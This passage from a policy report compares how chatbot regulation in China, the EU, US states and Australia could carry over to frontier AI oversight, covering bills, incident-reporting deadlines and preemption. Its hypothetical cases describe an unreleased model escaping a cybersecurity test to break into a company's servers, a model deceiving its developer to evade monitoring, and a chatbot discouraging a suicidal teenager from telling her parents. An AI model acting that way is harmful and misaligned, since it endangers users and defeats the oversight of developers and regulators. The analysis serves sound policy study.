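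CAISI has no statute of its own, so a commerce secretary could reorganize it again. A draft House bill from June 2026, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would give it one. According to a summary from Trahan's office, the center would write voluntary guidelines on matters such as resistance to attack and model tampering. Developers would have to report accidents to CAISI and undergo audits by private organizations that CAISI licensed, with penalties of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

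In July, Obernolte and Trahan published a narrower bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House, 2026). It would require large frontier developers to join a public register and disclose who owns them. A developer would have to report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, whereas California's SB 53 requires that report only if someone dies or is injured. The bill excludes risks from information that people could easily find elsewhere, so an evaluator would have to compare a model's answers with what is already public.

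### The FTC's companion inquiry

The FTC opened its companion chatbot inquiry under section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which lets it order companies to answer questions for a study even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. The seven companies had to explain, among other things, how they make money from users' engagement, approve characters, and test for harm before and after launch.

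| Federal action | Who acted | Legal basis | Could the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to seven chatbot companies, September 2025 | FTC | Section 6(b) | No |
| Access to models before release, from June 2026 | NSA and three departments | Executive order | Yes |
| License for foreign access to two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Commerce Department | Export control law | No, though it could sue |
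| Limited preview of GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Two White House offices | None | Yes, at some risk |

The FTC therefore had a firmer right to information than the officials who asked developers for early access. It could use section 6(b) to ask a developer about tests for dangerous capabilities. The FTC had this power before its inquiry into companion chatbots and had already used it on frontier developers. In January 2024 it sent orders to OpenAI, Anthropic and three large technology companies about their investments and partnerships.

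An inquiry like this first produces written answers for the FTC's files, and a public report can take years. The FTC questioned social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its findings in September 2024. It would have to bring a separate case to change a company's conduct. It is hard to see how the companion inquiry contributes to frontier oversight, since the June order does not mention the FTC and Lutnick's grounds for the Anthropic letter did not concern consumers.

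The law also makes it hard for the FTC to pass companies' answers to CAISI. The FTC may share confidential company material with law enforcement agencies that promise to use it only for law enforcement, but CAISI's testers are not law enforcement officers. If OpenAI told the FTC how it tests ChatGPT before a launch, the people studying GPT-5.6 for the White House would normally not have seen its answer.

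A Senate proposal would have the FTC enforce disclosure rules for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). If those included frontier developers, the FTC, which has questioned companion chatbot companies, would also check what developers disclose about their models. As with the state attorneys general, though, this overlap would be weak evidence that capacity built through chatbot regulation carries over to frontier oversight, because the FTC already polices false claims by companies of all kinds.

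### Chatbot bills in Congress

Congress has written several chatbot bills but enacted little. A list of federal AI legislation published in June by the law firm Steptoe (2026) includes only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which requires platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images, including deepfakes. The FTC enforces this requirement, which does not involve testing the models that make deepfakes.

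The GUARD Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to verify users' ages. The House's KIDS Act includes chatbot provisions in a larger package on children's online safety.

Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz wrote the CHATBOT Act, which Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) calls an early test of whether Congress can write child safety rules that survive First Amendment challenges. Parents of children under 13 would have to set up a family account, according to Schatz's office. Teenagers without one would get the most protective settings, and companies could not target advertising at children. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* reports that the committee supported the bill unanimously.

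Like most state chatbot laws, these bills deal mainly with age, consent and disclosure. The CHATBOT Act also calls for further study of how chatbots harm children. That study might give some agency a reason to hire researchers, but more of them would be psychologists than security engineers.

Senators have moved between consumer chatbots and frontier models more easily than agencies have. In December 2025, Schatz and Senator Katie Britt wrote to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI, about chatbots that encouraged suicidal thoughts in children. They asked for consistent safety disclosures whenever a company releases a model, according to *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies* (Sen. Katie Britt's office, 2025). Hawley, the GUARD Act's sponsor, now also supports mandatory testing of frontier models before release, though for national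 security reasons.

Campaign groups have done the same. In a September 2026 letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied organizations asked the Senate for binding standards and mandatory independent audits of advanced models. The signatories included Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies, which both work on children and families. The letter lists child chatbot safety among other measures that deserve attention, outside its minimum demands for a frontier law. Child safety groups are thus supporting frontier oversight, but as a system separate from chatbot regulation.

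### Preemption as a filter

Federal preemption could decide which state laws survive long enough to build any oversight capacity. Congress has not passed a general AI preemption law, and a president cannot cancel state laws by executive order. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that put pressure on them in other ways. It created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, for example as unconstitutional burdens on interstate commerce. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them.

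This order required the FTC to issue a statement explaining when federal consumer law overrides state laws that require AI models to change truthful output. The White House was therefore using its consumer regulator to limit state rules on models, while leaving the agency out of the federal government's own work on frontier risks.

The order directs White House advisers to draft a proposal for a national law that must not preempt otherwise lawful state protections for children. Frontier safety laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act get no such exemption. However, the exemption applies only to the proposal for Congress, and the section that creates the task force does not repeat it. The White House's opposition to Utah's HB 286 also showed that a child protection plan would not keep the White House from opposing a bill that regulated frontier developers.

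The Justice Department's first target was Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which concerned neither subject. The department intervened in a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI had brought against the law, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Schatz responded to the threat to funding with the GUARDRAILS Act, which would stop the December order from taking effect. Capitol Releases lists five Democratic co-sponsors.

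Congress could greatly expand federal oversight. The House draft would put CAISI into law and block state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Senate draft that Stan reported on in September would also override state AI laws, but it would let the federal government block unsafe models.

If Congress displaced the states' frontier laws but spared their chatbot laws, states would keep building expertise on chatbots but would find it nearly impossible to apply that expertise to frontier models. New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services would lose the incident reports it was set up to receive. California's attorney general would still get summaries of child safety audits but would have no frontier law to enforce using what the office learned from them.

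That expertise would then have to reach Washington, and state officials would be unlikely to bring it, because most would have no reason to leave their jobs. Private auditors are more likely to do so. A firm that gained experience on California's child safety audits could apply for a license from CAISI under the House draft. It would know how to handle a developer's confidential records, but it would still need people who could test a model for hacking skills.

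States could also lose staff during a three-year block. An office with no work would probably close or take on other duties, and the state would have to hire and train people again when the block ended. Rebuilding those teams would be harder than reviving SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

Frontier oversight could be just as strong even if less capacity carries over from chatbot regulation. A federal agency that could block a dangerous model would do more than a state office that only receives reports. The worst outcome would be preemption combined with the voluntary framework of June 2026, because developers could then decline federal testing and states could no longer require them to report anything.

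### The AI Safety Board bill

Senators have also proposed mandatory federal oversight with no connection to chatbot rules. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) in July. It would create an AI Risk Board at NIST, with members chosen by the Treasury, the NSA, the Commerce Department and the federal cybersecurity agency, along with outside experts. Members would need top secret clearances. At least 21 days before putting a frontier model on the market, a company would have to give the NSA's AI Security Center access to the model, including its weights. A company that broke that rule could face a penalty of at least $100,000 for each day the model was on sale without the center's security guidance.

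The July bill would also set up a voluntary incident database at NIST, open to reports from companies, public bodies, campaign groups and researchers. Its definition of a safety incident covers any AI system and includes events that materially raise the risk to human life or health, so a researcher could report a chatbot that encouraged a teenager's suicide. Federal chatbot regulators could end up using a reporting system designed by people worried about security, in which case capacity would carry over from frontier oversight to chatbot regulation.

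Warner and Schatz proposed a simpler and stronger bill in September. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have to:

- adopt safety plans;
- give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release;
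- report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there is an imminent threat to national security.

The bill would give the board a right to examine models, while the June order provides for shorter access that developers may refuse. An official could use this right to look for any severe risk, including help with biological weapons. None of this depends on an earlier chatbot rule. The argument for the bill came from that summer's security failures, in which AI agents broke into other organizations' systems.

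On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Cruz objected, saying that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges." He also wanted any federal standard to address the patchwork of state laws. Cruz and Schatz had agreed on family accounts for chatbots only months earlier, but their cooperation on child safety had not led them to agree on frontier oversight.

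Cruz is writing a rival bill on catastrophic risks with John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cites sources who said it was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. On the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Trump and technology executives signed voluntary commitments at the White House that make each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. The document says it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law.

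Schatz told reporters that the Senate should take up AI oversight in the session after the November elections, and should return sooner if an AI catastrophe happened first. In an October interview with Grube (*Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*, 2026), he argued that Congress should set the rules before something "horrifying" happens.

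## The cases compared

No government has extended a whole chatbot regime to frontier models, but several have built parts that could be extended. The table rates each case on the four components of state capacity. "Reused" means officials already use something they built for chatbots to oversee AI models more generally. "Reusable but unused" means officials could apply the component to frontier models after a modest change in law or practice. "Not reusable" means the component is missing or fits only one kind of harm.

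| Case | Inspection | Incident reporting | Staff | Legal concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, chatbot filing | Reused in part: a filing can replace an expert ethics review | Not reusable: the filing is a check before launch | Reusable but unused: reviewers test models, but for content | Probably reused: a second ministry's benchmark has the same 31 risks |
| China, companion rules | Reusable but unused: on-site checks, but only of companion services | Not reusable: officials dropped the duty to report | Reusable but unused: yearly reviews create steady work | Reusable but unused: a major technical change triggers a new assessment |
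| Italy, privacy cases | Not reusable: questions must concern personal data | Not reusable: covers only data breaches | Not reusable: no link to the AI Office | Reusable but unused: training a model needs a legal basis |
| EU, platform law | Reusable but unused: officials can demand access to algorithms | Not reusable: companies mainly file yearly risk assessments | Reused in part: the science service behind it also studies frontier evaluation | Reusable but unused: a "related system" may include the model |
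| EU, AI Office | Reusable but unused: officials inspecting a chatbot can enter premises | Not reusable: few chatbots count as high-risk | Reusable but unused: one office does both jobs, but it hired for models first | Reusable but unused: both sets of rules cover manipulation |
| California | Reusable but unused: registered auditors could check frontier developers | Not reusable: the yearly report counts crisis referrals | Not reusable: the chatbot laws fund no staff | Reusable but unused: "covered AI audit" includes frontier audits |
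| New York | Not reusable: the companion law adds no power to inspect | Not reusable: companies report to nobody | Not reusable: the companion law needs no technical staff | Not reusable: the definition fits only companions |
| Other states | Reusable but unused: Colorado can ask for extra metrics | Not reusable: the reports are yearly | Reusable but unused: Utah's AI office studies health apps | Reusable but unused: Utah compares a chatbot with a human therapist |
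| State attorneys general | Reusable but unused: they can demand records in deception cases | Not reusable: they learn from complaints and the press | Reusable but unused: their lawyers can read company records | Reusable but unused: a judge treated an app's design as a product |
| US federal government | Reusable but unused: the FTC can order companies to answer questions | Not reusable: the FTC's inquiry created no duty to report | Not reusable: other agencies test models | Not reusable: officials relied on security and export law |

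Only three of the forty cells show any reuse, and the most instructive is China's ethics review. The 2026 measures on AI ethics apply to research and development as well as public services. According to Han Kun (2026), they require an extra expert review for three kinds of project: systems that join people with machines and strongly affect their emotions or health, models that can steer public opinion, and highly autonomous systems for safety-sensitive settings. A developer can skip this review if it has already filed under the rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media or generative AI and the filing included an ethics review.

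A chatbot filing is therefore a reason for less scrutiny in a system that covers models before release. The CAC checks filings mainly for forbidden content, so a filing could exempt a highly autonomous system from review by people who might have examined its other capabilities.

Incident reporting has not carried over from chatbot laws to frontier rules in any of the cases. Chatbot laws require yearly reports or none, so the drafters of frontier rules had to find their deadlines elsewhere. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of frontier rules up to June 2026, notes that the 72-hour deadline in New York's RAISE Act is also common for data breaches and attacks on critical infrastructure. Illinois chose the same deadlines as California.

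Frontier rules also borrowed most of their legal concepts from one another. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI supplied the computing threshold that most state frontier bills still use. Many companies, academics and campaign groups then worked on both American bills and the EU's Code of Practice. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported SB 1047, the frontier bill California's governor vetoed in 2024, and soon afterwards chaired one of the EU code's working groups. CSIS calls this process "coevolution," and it explains why frontier laws resemble each other more than they resemble chatbot laws.

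### A chatbot worsens a suicidal crisis

Suppose that in January 2027 a 16-year-old has been confiding for weeks in a general-purpose chatbot that a large developer runs on its own frontier model. She mentions suicide, and the chatbot discourages her from telling her parents. She attempts suicide and survives with serious injuries, and the developer finds the conversations the next day.

In the EU, the AI Office would probably hear about the incident first. The developer would have to report it to the Office under Article 55 of the AI Act, and the Code of Practice sets deadlines of 15 days for serious harm to someone's health and ten days for a death. The Office could demand documents, test the model and, because it supervises the chatbot too, enter the developer's European premises. Its safety staff could repeat the conversation and measure how often the model gives similar answers. They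 would need a clinician to judge whether those answers made the crisis worse.

If she had used a small companion app running on another company's model, the app's maker would probably not have to file an incident report. A national authority might learn of the case from her family or the press. Italy's privacy regulator could temporarily block the app, as it did with Replika, but its investigation would focus on how the app used her data.

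In China the company would have to contact her guardian promptly if officials count weeks of confiding as continuing emotional interaction. It would not have to tell the CAC. The provincial office might learn of the case from a complaint, or from the company's next assessment report, which must cover how it handles users in crisis. The office could then order a new assessment. According to Latham & Watkins, officials who know of a safety incident can also summon the company's legal representative and require changes. The reviewers would be good at sampling the chatbot's answers but might have no training in suicide prevention.

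California has an office with that training, but it would never see the conversation. SB 243 requires companies to report yearly to the Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued in the preceding calendar year. A January 2027 case would first appear in the 2028 report, as one referral in a total, and only if the chatbot had shown her a referral. The California Legislature also barred companies from including anything beyond the referral count and their protocols, partly to protect users' privacy. This also prevents a worried company from using the report to describe a failure.

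The state's attorney general could demand the developer's records under consumer protection law once somebody complained. Lawyers would judge the developer's response, perhaps with an expert witness. New York's companion law might not cover a general-purpose chatbot, and the state's attorney general would also depend on a complaint. Colorado's attorney general would get a yearly report with no individual cases, although the act allows requests for more data. Nobody would have to tell a federal agency. The FTC could order the company to answer questions, but its staff would be studying the whole industry and would have no deadline to act.

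### A frontier model breaks out of a test

Suppose that in the same month an unreleased model escapes from an internal cybersecurity test. It uses stolen passwords to enter a logistics company's servers and copies files. Nobody is hurt, but the company loses about $1 million. The developer discovers the break-in the next morning.

China has the shortest deadline, which comes from cybersecurity law. Since November 2025, companies that run networks have had four hours to report a "relatively major" incident to the provincial CAC office, according to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025). A direct loss of more than RMB 5 million (about $700,000) makes an incident relatively major, so the logistics company would have to report. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. Inside Privacy's *China amends cybersecurity law and incident reporting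 regime* adds that a full report is due within 72 hours and a further analysis within 30 days of fixing the problem.

The victim would have to describe the source of the attack but might not know that it was an AI model. It is less clear whether the developer must also report. The official definition of an incident includes harm from software defects and failures, according to DLA Piper's *New stricter and 4-hour data breach reporting requirements for certain incidents* (2025), but here the harm was on someone else's network. The developer would have a reason to report, since companies that took proper precautions and reported promptly can escape punishment, while those that conceal an incident with serious consequences face heavier penalties.

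The provincial office could ask about the attack, but the chatbot filing rules would give it no right to test an unreleased model. Judging the answer would also require network security specialists rather than its chatbot reviewers. If the servers were abroad, the CAC might hear nothing about the attack, because the rules appear to cover only incidents within China's borders.

In Europe, the AI Office would have the best-qualified readers, since many of its safety staff come from cybersecurity. The Code of Practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. The Office could then demand documents and, if its disputed authority over unreleased models held up, test the model. If the copied files contained personal data, the logistics company would also have to notify its national privacy regulator, which would mostly ask about those files.

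California's frontier law would probably not require an immediate report. Nobody was hurt, and the loss is far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe. The best remaining argument for requiring one is that the model deceived its developer to get around monitoring. But the deception would have to occur outside a test designed to provoke it, according to the text of *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

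The Office of Emergency Services might instead find the episode mentioned in the developer's summary of risks from internal use, which is due every three months unless the developer proposes another reasonable schedule. The logistics company could also report the episode, since members of the public can report incidents, but officials are required to review only developers' reports. Officials cannot demand the test logs. The gap may last, because the yearly review that SB 53 requires covers the definitions of frontier models and their developers but not the definition of an incident.

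New York would learn of the break-in within 72 hours if it counted as a safety incident under the RAISE Act. The amended act borrowed several key definitions from SB 53, so the break-in may not count. The new office in the Department of Financial Services could try to clarify this by writing rules. If the model had broken into a bank, the bank would have to report it within 72 hours anyway, under the department's older cybersecurity rules.

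The National Security Agency and CAISI have some of the best people to judge the developer's answer. CSIS reports that CAISI has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before release. But no federal AI law would require the developer to tell either agency about the break-in. State consumer protection law would hardly apply, since nobody had bought the model.

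### Which chatbot rules give officials experience

Legislators can write a chatbot rule that keeps an official busy every month or one that no official ever has to think about. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, compare Australia's online safety code, the companion laws of California and New York, and OpenAI's own policies. They sort the measures into three groups:

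- "Locks and blocks" limit access or content, through age checks and filters.
- Relational measures address unhealthy attachment, for example by reminding users that they are talking to a machine or moving a distressed user to a less emotive model.
- Accountability measures require reports, complaint channels and answers to a regulator.

They find that none of the four approaches fully combines all three groups. OpenAI's policies do the most about unhealthy attachment, but nobody can enforce them.

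Governments also learn different things from these groups. Officials learn little about the model from locks and blocks. They learn about emotional dependence from relational rules, which helps with manipulation but little else in frontier oversight. Accountability duties are the most widely useful, because a right to ask questions and a duty to answer promptly apply to any harm.

Companies covered by Australia's code must handle complaints, refer appropriate ones to the eSafety Commissioner (the country's online safety regulator), file yearly compliance reports and appoint trust and safety staff. Penalties can reach AUD 49.9 million. If the 16-year-old's parents complained there, the company might have to pass the complaint on, and officials could question the company without suing.

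The Australian code also covers platforms that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. They must enforce terms requiring customers to follow Australian law and report to the commissioner. That gives officials regular contact with the companies that host open-weight models, which China's filing system mostly misses. But the code is about pornography, self-harm and violent material, so none of this contact has to involve cyberattacks.

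Fraser and colleagues, one of whom holds an honorary advisory role with the eSafety Commissioner, worked from legal texts and did not observe regulators at work. Their comparison therefore shows that Australian law creates work for technical staff, but not whether the commissioner has hired enough of them.

Evidence from other regulators suggests that legal powers arrive well before staff. The European Commission hired later than planned even though it had a dedicated fee for platform supervision. In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom began enforcing age checks under the Online Safety Act in July 2025. Ofcom has said that the act applies to chatbots but conceded that it had not settled how to turn the act's duties into workable rules for them, according to *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025), by researchers at New York University's CSMaP.

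CSMaP's explanation is that online safety laws assume a stock of existing material that officials can classify. A chatbot instead writes each answer on the spot, and the same question can produce different answers. A regulator that wants to know whether a chatbot is safe for children therefore has to test how it behaves, which is closer to frontier evaluation than content classification is. The CAC had to make this change when it extended its filing system to chatbots.

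But a regulator can avoid the change by sticking to age checks, which are easier to verify. CSMaP thinks rules requiring companies to test their models and show how they reduce risks may suit chatbots better, but it finds these rules vague so far and possibly hard to enforce. Vague testing duties would leave a regulator unsure whom to hire.

Regulators can also learn from the industry. Australian companies drafted the code that the eSafety Commissioner approved and enforces. Fraser and colleagues think the resulting contact helps both sides respond quickly to problems, but warn that it also raises the risk of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it supervises. Utah's AI office and China's standards committees have accepted a similar risk in return for contact with industry. The risk is greater for frontier models, because only a few companies know how the models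 work and agencies have few other sources to learn from.

### Do the skills transfer?

Someone good at checking that chatbots are safe for children may be poorly prepared to test a model for dangerous capabilities. Content reviewers can work with pass rates, as they do in China, whereas someone testing for severe risks wants to know the worst a determined expert could get out of the model.

Frontier oversight also requires different subject knowledge. SB 53 excludes risks from publicly available information, as the FRONTIER Act would. To apply that exclusion to a biological weapon, an official must know what a competent biologist could already learn from published work. Child psychologists and most lawyers could not make that comparison. Test results are also harder to handle, because a file of questions that led a model to explain how to make a pathogen is itself dangerous. The people who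 hold it need secure computers and perhaps security clearances.

Much of an investigation involves neither biology nor hacking. After the hypothetical break-in, officials would have to establish when the developer noticed, who had access to the test machine, which logs survived and whether they supported the developer's account. Regulators already do this kind of work on chatbots, as Italy's privacy officials did with Replika and Kentucky's lawyers did with Character.AI. People with this experience know how to draft a demand that a company cannot answer evasively and how to keep evidence usable in court.

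Investigators could use those skills to find out whether the developer reported on time and described the break-in honestly, but not whether the model would escape again or whether the repaired test environment would hold it. This limit matters less under California's frontier law because officials there receive summaries to read, and general investigative skills would cover much of that work. The AI Office can test models itself, and it needs specialists to make that power useful. An agency that starts with chatbot investigators could add a small technical team later, as long as it doesn't assume that a well-documented test is a good one.

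### What separates strong from weak carry-over

Four features make it easier for a government to apply its experience regulating chatbots to frontier models, and no regime that began with chatbots has all four.

**A single regulator.** Staff can apply what they learned from regulating chatbots to frontier AI only if their agency oversees both. The CAC and the AI Office both come close to this. In California, even lawful sharing between offices would be difficult, because the Office of Emergency Services must limit access to reports on internal use to people with a specific need to know. That is sensible security, but officials who read chatbot audits will rarely see those reports. Even a single regulator is not enough if the law limits how its teams share evidence, as EU law does.

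The CAC could reuse a filing by adding a cyberattack test to a form that companies already complete. American states have the beginnings of something similar. SB 53 lets a developer publish its safety information inside a larger document such as a system card, the report that AI companies commonly issue with a new model. OpenAI's reports already cover both mental health and weapons risks, so two regulators could read one document. SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident rule in place of the state rule, if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. No state has a similar arrangement between its chatbot and frontier laws. China's ethics review shows that such an arrangement helps only if the first filing covered the risks that the second regulator cares about.

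**Rules that bind the model's developer.** Most chatbot laws apply to whoever runs the service, so the regulator of a companion app built on another company's model may never deal with that company.

A law that applies only once a service is public does not cover an unreleased model like the one in the invented break-in. Rules that bind developers before release are also the hardest feature to add later, because extending a consumer law to unreleased models means asking legislators to regulate research, while merging two offices or redesigning a form is mostly administrative work.

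Lawmakers can be reluctant to require outside evaluations of frontier AI. California added such a requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the bill passed, according to CSIS. The Illinois frontier bill, SB 315, kept its requirement, so a firm that learns to audit chatbots in California may find its first frontier customer in Illinois.

**Funding.** A regulator can leave its legal powers unused for years and still have them, but its team will break up without money. The European platform fee is the best example of steady funding among these cases, but it can pay only for platform supervision. A fee that also covered frontier models would let the same person supervise both.
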